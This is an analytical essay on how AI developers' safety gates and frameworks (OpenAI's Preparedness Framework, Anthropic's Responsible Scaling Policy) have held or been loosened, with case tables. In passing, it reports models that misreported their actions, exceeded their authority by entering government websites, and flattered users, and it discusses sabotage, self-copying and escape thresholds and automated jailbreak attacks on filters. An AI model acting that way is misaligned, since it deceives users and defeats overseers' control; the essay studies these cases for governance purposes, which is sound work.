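Developers also rarely need to cancel a release, because they can train a model further when it fails a test. If a model deceives users too often in August, for example, the developer might train it for three more weeks, test it again and launch it in September. The test has improved the model and delayed it, but outsiders see an ordinary launch. OpenAI disclosed one such adjustment with GPT-6.2 Astra. After finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before, it changed which high-risk requests the model would refuse. Tests probably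 affect releases much more often than the short list of cancellations suggests.

Safety tests are meant to prompt this kind of repair, but a pass can be misleading if nobody counts the attempts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a safety test. If its developer makes ineffective changes and tests it five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, assuming the results are independent. The system card could then truthfully report a pass. Training aimed at the test can also produce a misleading pass, because the model may learn to do well on the tested tasks and behave as before on others. Developers could reduce both problems by reporting how many versions failed before release and by keeping some tests from the staff who train the model.

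Overruled warnings are just as hard to count. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders may not learn of every disagreement. One cancelled release would be much more impressive if the company's safety staff had objected once than if they had objected twenty times. The public record shows how many cancellations are known but not how many objections were made, so outsiders cannot calculate how often an objection succeeds.

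### Safety as a cover

Some AI researchers suspected in 2019 that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity, since calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises how powerful it is. Another possible motive for withholding a model is cost. The largest models are expensive to run, and a company that can't serve everyone might prefer to cite safety as the reason.

The evidence mostly suggests that Anthropic did not restrict Mythos Preview to save computing power. It offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, which would increase demand for computing power, and it could have limited demand by charging more. Its choice of partners fits the security explanation, since they included companies and groups that maintain widely used software. The choice would also have made commercial sense, because many of the same companies are among the most valuable customers an AI developer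 could have. Not all of the publicity was welcome, as Semafor reported that the model's abilities had prompted regulatory scrutiny.

The timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra news is somewhat suspicious. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, and cancelling a model made that call more credible. But OpenAI gave up the chance to show developers a new model and had to admit that its latest product misled people. Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents got into government websites without permission, so another model that exceeded its authority would have been a serious liability.

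OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want an agent that does things they never asked for and then misreports them, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing it. The decision is therefore good evidence that the company's tests can stop a release, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a popular model that terrorists could use. Withholding a model because it crossed a biological threshold would be harder for a company, since most customers would never notice the danger and would wonder why they couldn't have the model.

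Wanting good publicity doesn't make a decision insincere, and Amodei is open about wanting it. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on responsible practices winning over staff, customers and the press, so that rivals copy those practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. On this view, a company that holds back a model should get public credit for it. The weakness is that much of the useful work, such as another month of testing before anyone has announced a launch date, gets no credit because the public can't see it.

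The table sets out the cases by date, including GPT-6 Astra for comparison.

| Case | What the company stopped, and for how long | Did a test result cause it? | Written gate or managers' choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of the full model, for almost nine months | No; OpenAI feared misuse after seeing what the model wrote | Managers' choice |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Publication of the weights, for about three weeks on safety grounds | No; OpenAI wanted time for more tests | The framework required tests; managers chose to extend them |
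| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release, with no planned end | Yes, evidence of its hacking ability | Probably managers' choice |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Parts of development and release, for an unknown time | Partly; the Hugging Face break-in also contributed | Partly a written gate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release of this version, for good; a successor followed in November | Yes, worse results on honesty and on staying within scope | Apparently managers' choice, using an unpublished standard |
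| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Access beyond selected users; length not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | General release, until misuse filters improve | No specific result established | Managers' choice |

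## How gates give way under pressure

A gate is little burden to a developer until a model has to pass it. Then each week of waiting means lost sales and gives rivals time to catch up, so managers have reason to hurry the tests or reword the rule. Some changes are sensible, because the companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and a few early promises proved unworkable. But experience should also show that some rules were too weak, and most of the changes Zhu traced weakened the frameworks.

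### Less time for testing

Testers get a model after engineers have finished most of it, and often after executives have chosen a launch date. If training runs late, the easiest way to keep that date is to shorten the tests. OpenAI's managers can do this without breaking the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets no minimum length for testing.

The framework was five months old in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o as the main model for ChatGPT. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

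In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess a new model, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but got days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester called this "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

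The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair, because testers can now reuse many tests they once had to invent, and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But nobody can speed up a trial in which novices spend weeks learning laboratory work. If testers have only days, they have to rely on automated tests, which measure the danger least directly.

OpenAI effectively made this its policy four days after the Financial Times report, when it published version 2 of the framework. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated "scalable evaluations". Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, follow only if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

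The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that a company that won't delay a launch would do better to move some of its testing to another time and allow a safety buffer than to rush all of it in before release. For example, it could test an unfinished version thoroughly six weeks before launch, assume that the final model will be somewhat more capable, and treat any score near the threshold as over it. Only models close to the threshold would then have to wait. OpenAI's framework has no such buffer. It describes the result of any one round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but a company can't rule out a danger without an upper limit on what the model can do.

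A rushed test, like any loosened test, lets more dangerous models through while the written threshold stays the same. Staffing cuts could have the same effect. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's framework sets no staffing level that outsiders could check. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard included an expected level, which Anthropic only just met when it activated the standard, with 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related work.

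### Changing a standard just before it applies

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is also the best-documented case of a company loosening a requirement shortly before having to meet it. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed they were necessary. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrowed standard.

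The change concerned employees who might steal the model's weights. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer secretly working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" one. Anthropic counts employees as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Other employees count as basic insiders. Anthropic did not say how many of its staff were in each group.

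Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

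The biological argument may be right about likelihood, but it understates the damage. One thief can publish the weights, and then anyone can use an unguarded copy that Anthropic cannot patch. Anthropic's own report on activating ASL-3 warned that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unmonitored access its threat model focused on. The standard still covered criminal gangs, and a gang that takes over an engineer's account can do whatever that engineer can do.

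The argument about AI research fits badly with the rest of the policy. Version 2.2 still required a model that crossed the lower AI-research threshold to have ASL-3 security, which is meant to prevent theft. If theft mattered at that threshold, it was odd to exclude the employees best placed to commit it.

Anthropic was probably better protected against its own staff than the new wording required. Access to the weights required a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and it expired automatically. These controls would hinder a lone dishonest engineer as well as an outside hacker. But they make the timing of the change harder to understand, because Anthropic never said which part of the old standard it could not or would not meet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Opus 4 would have passed the gate as it stood on May 13.

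Anthropic had dropped a related promise about six weeks before it narrowed the standard. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. A company that keeps this promise never has to write the next set of rules while a model is waiting to be released. Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, replaced it with a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so defining the whole next level in advance added needless complexity.

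*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that, after the release of Opus 4, a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. That was true, but the policy lacked the warning tests that the original promise had covered. Anthropic's objection to neat levels is reasonable, yet it could have written those tests for each dangerous ability separately.

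### Dropping categories and levels

Every category in a framework adds tests to each launch and another possible reason to stop it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded models on persuasion, along with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It rated a model Critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2, just before it released o3. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

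OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration, but also noted that persuasiveness is not dangerous in itself. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes much else in version 2 but agrees with removing persuasion, with some remaining worry about manipulation and deception.

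The best objection concerns OpenAI's rule that a tracked harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people might be unable to undo the effects of a very persuasive model because it had persuaded them not to try. This does not describe ordinary propaganda well, since other people can expose and answer it, but it fits the old Critical threshold for persuasion. OpenAI could have kept that threshold and dropped only the lower ones.

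The category has since partly returned. OpenAI lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium grades, saying they had played no part in its operations. This was less harmful than it looks, because the check that relied on Medium was a bad one. Medium was the highest grade at which OpenAI could release a model, and to check whether safeguards had brought a model down to it, OpenAI repeated the capability tests with the safeguards on. But a model that refuses a plain question looks harmless until someone finds a jailbreak. OpenAI now calls the method flawed, and version 2 instead requires evidence about how well each safeguard works.

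Outsiders lost a way to estimate how far individual models were from danger. Mowshowitz had used the four grades to do this, placing GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 in cybersecurity on a scale where 4 was Critical. If OpenAI now reports only that a model is below High, readers can't tell how far below it is.

A less noticed change may matter more than either of these. Under the first framework, a model was Critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape with its own weights, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. For a Critical rating, Version 2 requires a "superhuman" research agent or a fivefold acceleration of AI development that lasts for months. It also moved self-copying to a list of research topics, which have no release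 thresholds, because OpenAI considered the threat too poorly understood for a full category. A Critical rating can halt development, so OpenAI could now continue developing a model that it would have had to stop developing under the first framework.

### Using rivals as a reason

If one company holds back a dangerous model while a competitor sells an equally dangerous one, the cautious company loses customers and the public may be hardly any safer. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

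In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomes the clause because he would rather a company relax its safeguards openly than silently, but he doubts that OpenAI would keep its promise to stay ahead. He also sees a useful incentive in the public announcement, since it would expose the careless rival, but he wants OpenAI to name that rival and explain what it did. He suggests having a trusted third party compare the safeguards, because otherwise two companies could each call the other reckless.

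OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival still lets it weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards stopped 95 percent of attacks and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 65 percent and still keep the promise. Other companies with similar clauses could follow, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

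How much this would increase the overall risk depends on what attackers do. An attacker who makes one attempt on the rival's model succeeds 40 percent of the time whatever OpenAI does. If an attacker tries each model once and the results are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 43 percent before OpenAI's change (1 − 0.95 × 0.60) and 61 percent afterwards (1 − 0.65 × 0.60). OpenAI would have to know which kind of attacker is more typical before it could honestly say that the risk had not risen.

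Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 was looser because it let the company lower its safeguards based on a forecast that a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026 it dropped its general commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, a change that Williams and Freund examine in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

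Under its current policy, Anthropic may also have to strengthen its safeguards because of its rivals. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models until it can. Requiring this of all competitors greatly weakens the promise, because Anthropic is no longer bound by it if even one of them can't make that argument.

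### Trusting product metrics over testers

Before launching an update, a company can show it to a small share of users and count how many like it. Testers who feel that something is wrong have no comparable number. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model endorse almost anything users told it, and Rolling Stone reported that this could interact dangerously with mental illness. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that days before OpenAI withdrew the update, one of its employees had boasted publicly that the company had never shipped a change to its main GPT-4o models so quickly.

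OpenAI explained the mistake in a post on May 2. Its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. It then judged the result partly by whether people liked it, so a more flattering model was likely to do better. The persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped ten days before the update would probably not have helped, because its tests focused on whether a model could change people's views.

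OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. The promise addresses the right problem, because it lets testers stop a launch before they have numbers to prove their case. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with honesty and unauthorized actions, which was consistent with the promise. But the model had also done worse in measured evaluations, so the decision did not show whether testers' unease alone would have been enough.

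### Going around the gate

A company can also leave a gate in place and not use it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases before the public got them. In June 2024, the New York Times reported, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

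Companies routinely try out new features on a small part of the public. Staff may not think of such a trial as a release, but its users face the same model as they would in a release. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by covering every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally and significant changes in how it deploys an existing one. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also required the company to document how models running on a partner's systems would meet the standard's criteria. Neither rule works unless the partner tells the developer about the trial in time.

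Anthropic's known lapses were smaller, and it disclosed them itself. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer.

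Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe of the late tests, which the company said had improved with the extra days. Weak elicitation is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic considered a large underestimate of the model's capabilities unlikely and began to track such gaps systematically.

Anthropic concluded from the lapses that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a requirement to use 1 percent of a model's computing power for elicitation. These may have been good decisions, but a company that relaxes the requirements it misses can improve its compliance record without improving its safety work.

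OpenAI's old promises received less public attention. In its first framework, the company promised that qualified, independent outsiders would audit its risk scores and that testers would use models specially trained for each kind of misuse. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored both promises. Version 2 provides for outside testing only when OpenAI decides a release warrants it, which the commentary calls "weaker but more honest".

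### Telling erosion from correction

An outsider can judge a change in the rules by asking whether the company made it before knowing which model or result it would affect, whether the company explained it publicly, whether anyone outside management reviewed it, and whether the same revision made any rule stricter. If the company is learning from experience, the answer to most of these questions should be yes. The timing question will be the hardest for a company that changed the rule so it could launch a model.

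| Change | Before the result was known? | Explained? | Reviewed from outside? | Stricter anywhere? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | No, it had just missed the old one | Yes, with the lapses | By its trust | Yes, including a new AI-research threshold | Mostly correction |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define ASL-4 first, March 2025 | Partly; it was already preparing for ASL-3 | Yes, in the change log | By its trust | Yes, a new threshold for state weapons programs | Mixed |
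| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Unclear; o3 was about to launch | Yes | Outside consultation on the framework, but no outside approval | Yes, on misaligned models used internally | Mixed |
| OpenAI drops Low and Medium, April 2025 | Unclear; o3 was about to launch | Briefly | As above | Yes, on evidence that safeguards work | Mostly correction |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause, April 2025 | Yes, it concerned future releases | Yes | As above | Yes, in the same revision | Depends on how OpenAI uses it |
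| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security, May 2025 | No, it had already chosen to apply ASL-3 | Yes, as a "minor revision" | By its trust | No | Closest to erosion |

Anthropic looks better in the column on outside review than it should. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about each change, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and the policy did not require the trust's advice to be published. A company also shouldn't get much credit for a stricter rule that won't affect it soon. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold concerning help to state weapons programs, which Opus 4 did not reach.

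A rule change just before a launch may be an honest correction, since people often discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it. The company can address suspicion about the timing by applying the new rule only to later models. Anthropic could have held Opus 4 to the old security standard, or published an account of where the model fell short and why that was safe. In either case, it could then have narrowed the standard for the next model.

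The four questions can't detect hurried tests, ignored testers or an unapproved trial, because none of these changes the wording of a rule. In such cases it is more useful to ask how the public found out. Anthropic reported its 2024 lapses without any publicly known outside pressure, whereas OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users noticed the problem. A former OpenAI employee made the Bing test public about a year and a half after it took place. When a company's failures become public only through leaks, its staff have little reason to expect consequences for the next one.

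OpenAI's next revision will be a harder case. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has since released Astra, so it can no longer write the rules for Critical cyber models before knowing which model they will affect. It could still publish the changes marked against the old version and let outside testers comment before the new version takes effect. It could also set a standard for Critical safeguards that Astra would have failed, if evidence since its release supports a standard that strict.

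## How parallel tracks work, and why Anthropic moved toward one

A parallel track doesn't delay a release when safety work runs late, so a company that relies on one needs another way to keep the work on schedule. It can publish safety goals with dates, so outsiders notice when it misses one. It can reserve staff and computing power for safety, so product teams don't take them. After a release, it can watch how people use the model and repair safeguards that fail. It can also assess the risk from all its models every few months and let outsiders check the assessment.

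Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 24, 2026, provides for all of this except reserved staff and computing power. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI.

### What took the place of the pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic split its old requirements into plans it will carry out regardless of what other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The table shows both as of version 3.4.

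| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
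| Commit sabotage, for instance inside an AI company, that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its risk reports | A strong argument that models will not do this |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Finish several roadmap goals; publish risk reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals |

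The second row shows how much Anthropic gave up. Under version 2.2, a model at the higher weapons threshold would have needed safeguards that Anthropic had not yet specified, and this rule could have caused a long, unplanned halt. Version 3 removed the rule, so the company can respond to such a model by extending safeguards it already has.

The safety roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic gives the full version to its employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a redacted version. The company promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it cannot meet that goal.

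Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whereas a system card comes out with each model. In the risk report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose missed roadmap goals and any notable departures from the safeguards it described last time. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This is an advance, but Anthropic could report that the risk was high and release the model anyway.

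Two promises to delay a model remain in an appendix, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI-research threshold in the table's last row. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but this promise involves no delay.

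None of these promises would delay a model if Anthropic were in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic would feel the most pressure to hurry in that situation, which is probably also the most likely one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in November 2026, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close.

### What still has to come before a release

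Version 3 keeps a few requirements that work as gates. In the most important one, Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that can help people with basic training make weapons, so releasing such a model without them would break the promise. Williams and Freund point out, however, that the policy leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these unconditional promises.

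The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve relevant deployment decisions. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly assessed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks without waiting for the next risk report.

One rule is stricter than before. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Version 2.2 only required Anthropic to inform them. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays "a major role", and the chief executive and the officer have an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

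Outside review does not have to come before deployment. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers then receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, and may later require this.

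### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months, and two of the revisions redefined the AI-research threshold. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which readers interpreted in different ways. In April, Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the input to research rarely doubles the output. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold corresponds to 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

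In July, version 3.4 clarified that the threshold is not crossed when AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI's help restores the old rate. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without triggering the threshold's requirements.

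Version 3.3, from May, made the threshold for new kinds of weapon broader in one way and narrower in another. The earlier wording covered a model that could significantly help a moderately funded team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but only if the model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists throughout the design and use of the weapon. A model could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one, or the new one but not the old.

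Two changes affected who can check Anthropic's work. Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over outside review. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to show the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive research as the company grew, but it relies on these employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. They can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns publicly.

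Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic did so in November, when it stopped general releases of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 was still Anthropic's current policy on December 2.

### The dispute over the broken promise

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to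 act, but uncertainty about whether a model has crossed one is a poor argument for action.

Some safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest of RAND's security levels, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

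Anthropic's third reason was that stopping alone might do no good. It argued that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

This last argument works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose four companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls by about a quarter, to 3.0 percent, provided the others don't speed up or become more careless. Stopping would do much less to prevent an attack by a terrorist, who could use another company's model.

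Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

A footnote to the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so defenders can reply that the promise was never absolute. The history favors the critics on this point. Williams and Freund show that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, but its own summary of that revision described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented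 adequate safeguards". Readers could reasonably take this at face value, and Williams and Freund fault the company for failing to correct them.

The better defense is that keeping the promise could have made Anthropic less honest. If crossing a threshold could force a company to halt, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that their model is just below it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They were alarmed at first but came to prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still thought the change made the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

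The timing counts somewhat against Anthropic, because it made the change with a particular model in view. Earlier in February 2026, it had concluded, with difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower AI-research threshold. Version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the written case for safety that crossing it would have required. Anthropic gained little from this in practice, because it was already writing reports to the same standard.

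Amodei has since made a broader promise. He wrote in November that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed AI could be built safely. He did not say what evidence would change that belief.

### Goals met, moved and dropped

Anthropic's record on its roadmap is good for security and misuse but weaker for alignment. The table draws on the current roadmap and on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of its former goals.

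| Goal | First target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no follow-up goal |
| List what a highly isolated research environment would need | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype to verify which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
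| Check training and behavior against the constitution, Anthropic's published principles for Claude | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Outdo the bug bounty program at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | January 1, 2027 | Open |
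| Make a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with new goals added |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared it with the people in its bug bounty program on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself and has not yet published the details, but the test was specific enough that the system could have failed it.

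On a parallel track, a company can move the dates for safety work, as Anthropic did with its isolated research environment. It delayed the environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It then counted the goal as broadly achieved, although it had done little of the corresponding work on physical security. A gate might have made Anthropic finish the less useful project first. But a company that can always move a date will sometimes do so for worse reasons, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the good reasons from the bad.

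Anthropic retired the alignment goal 18 days after its target date. It had kept the constitution public and run the assessments it promised. It had also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely. But it admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. The goal had also included a promise to audit any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. When Anthropic retired the goal, it restated only the promise to keep the public constitution up to date. It still publishes alignment assessments, but the roadmap no longer requires them before a release.

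The commitment to keep setting goals is weak too. After finishing the report on customer data, Anthropic decided not to set a new dated goal because "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but the public cannot see those processes, and the roadmap was meant to show the public what Anthropic was doing.

### What the August risk report understated

Anthropic's first two risk reports revealed a lot. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and runs to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", disclosed an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers, and gave a worse rating than before for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be skeptical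 of such reports, because the company had disclosed alarming things that it could have kept quiet.

The classifier gap is a good argument for having a parallel track as well as gates. A company may check its safeguards thoroughly before a release and then fail to notice when they stop working. A rule that only forbids the release can't help by then, but a requirement to report on the safeguards every few months gives the company a reason to keep checking them.

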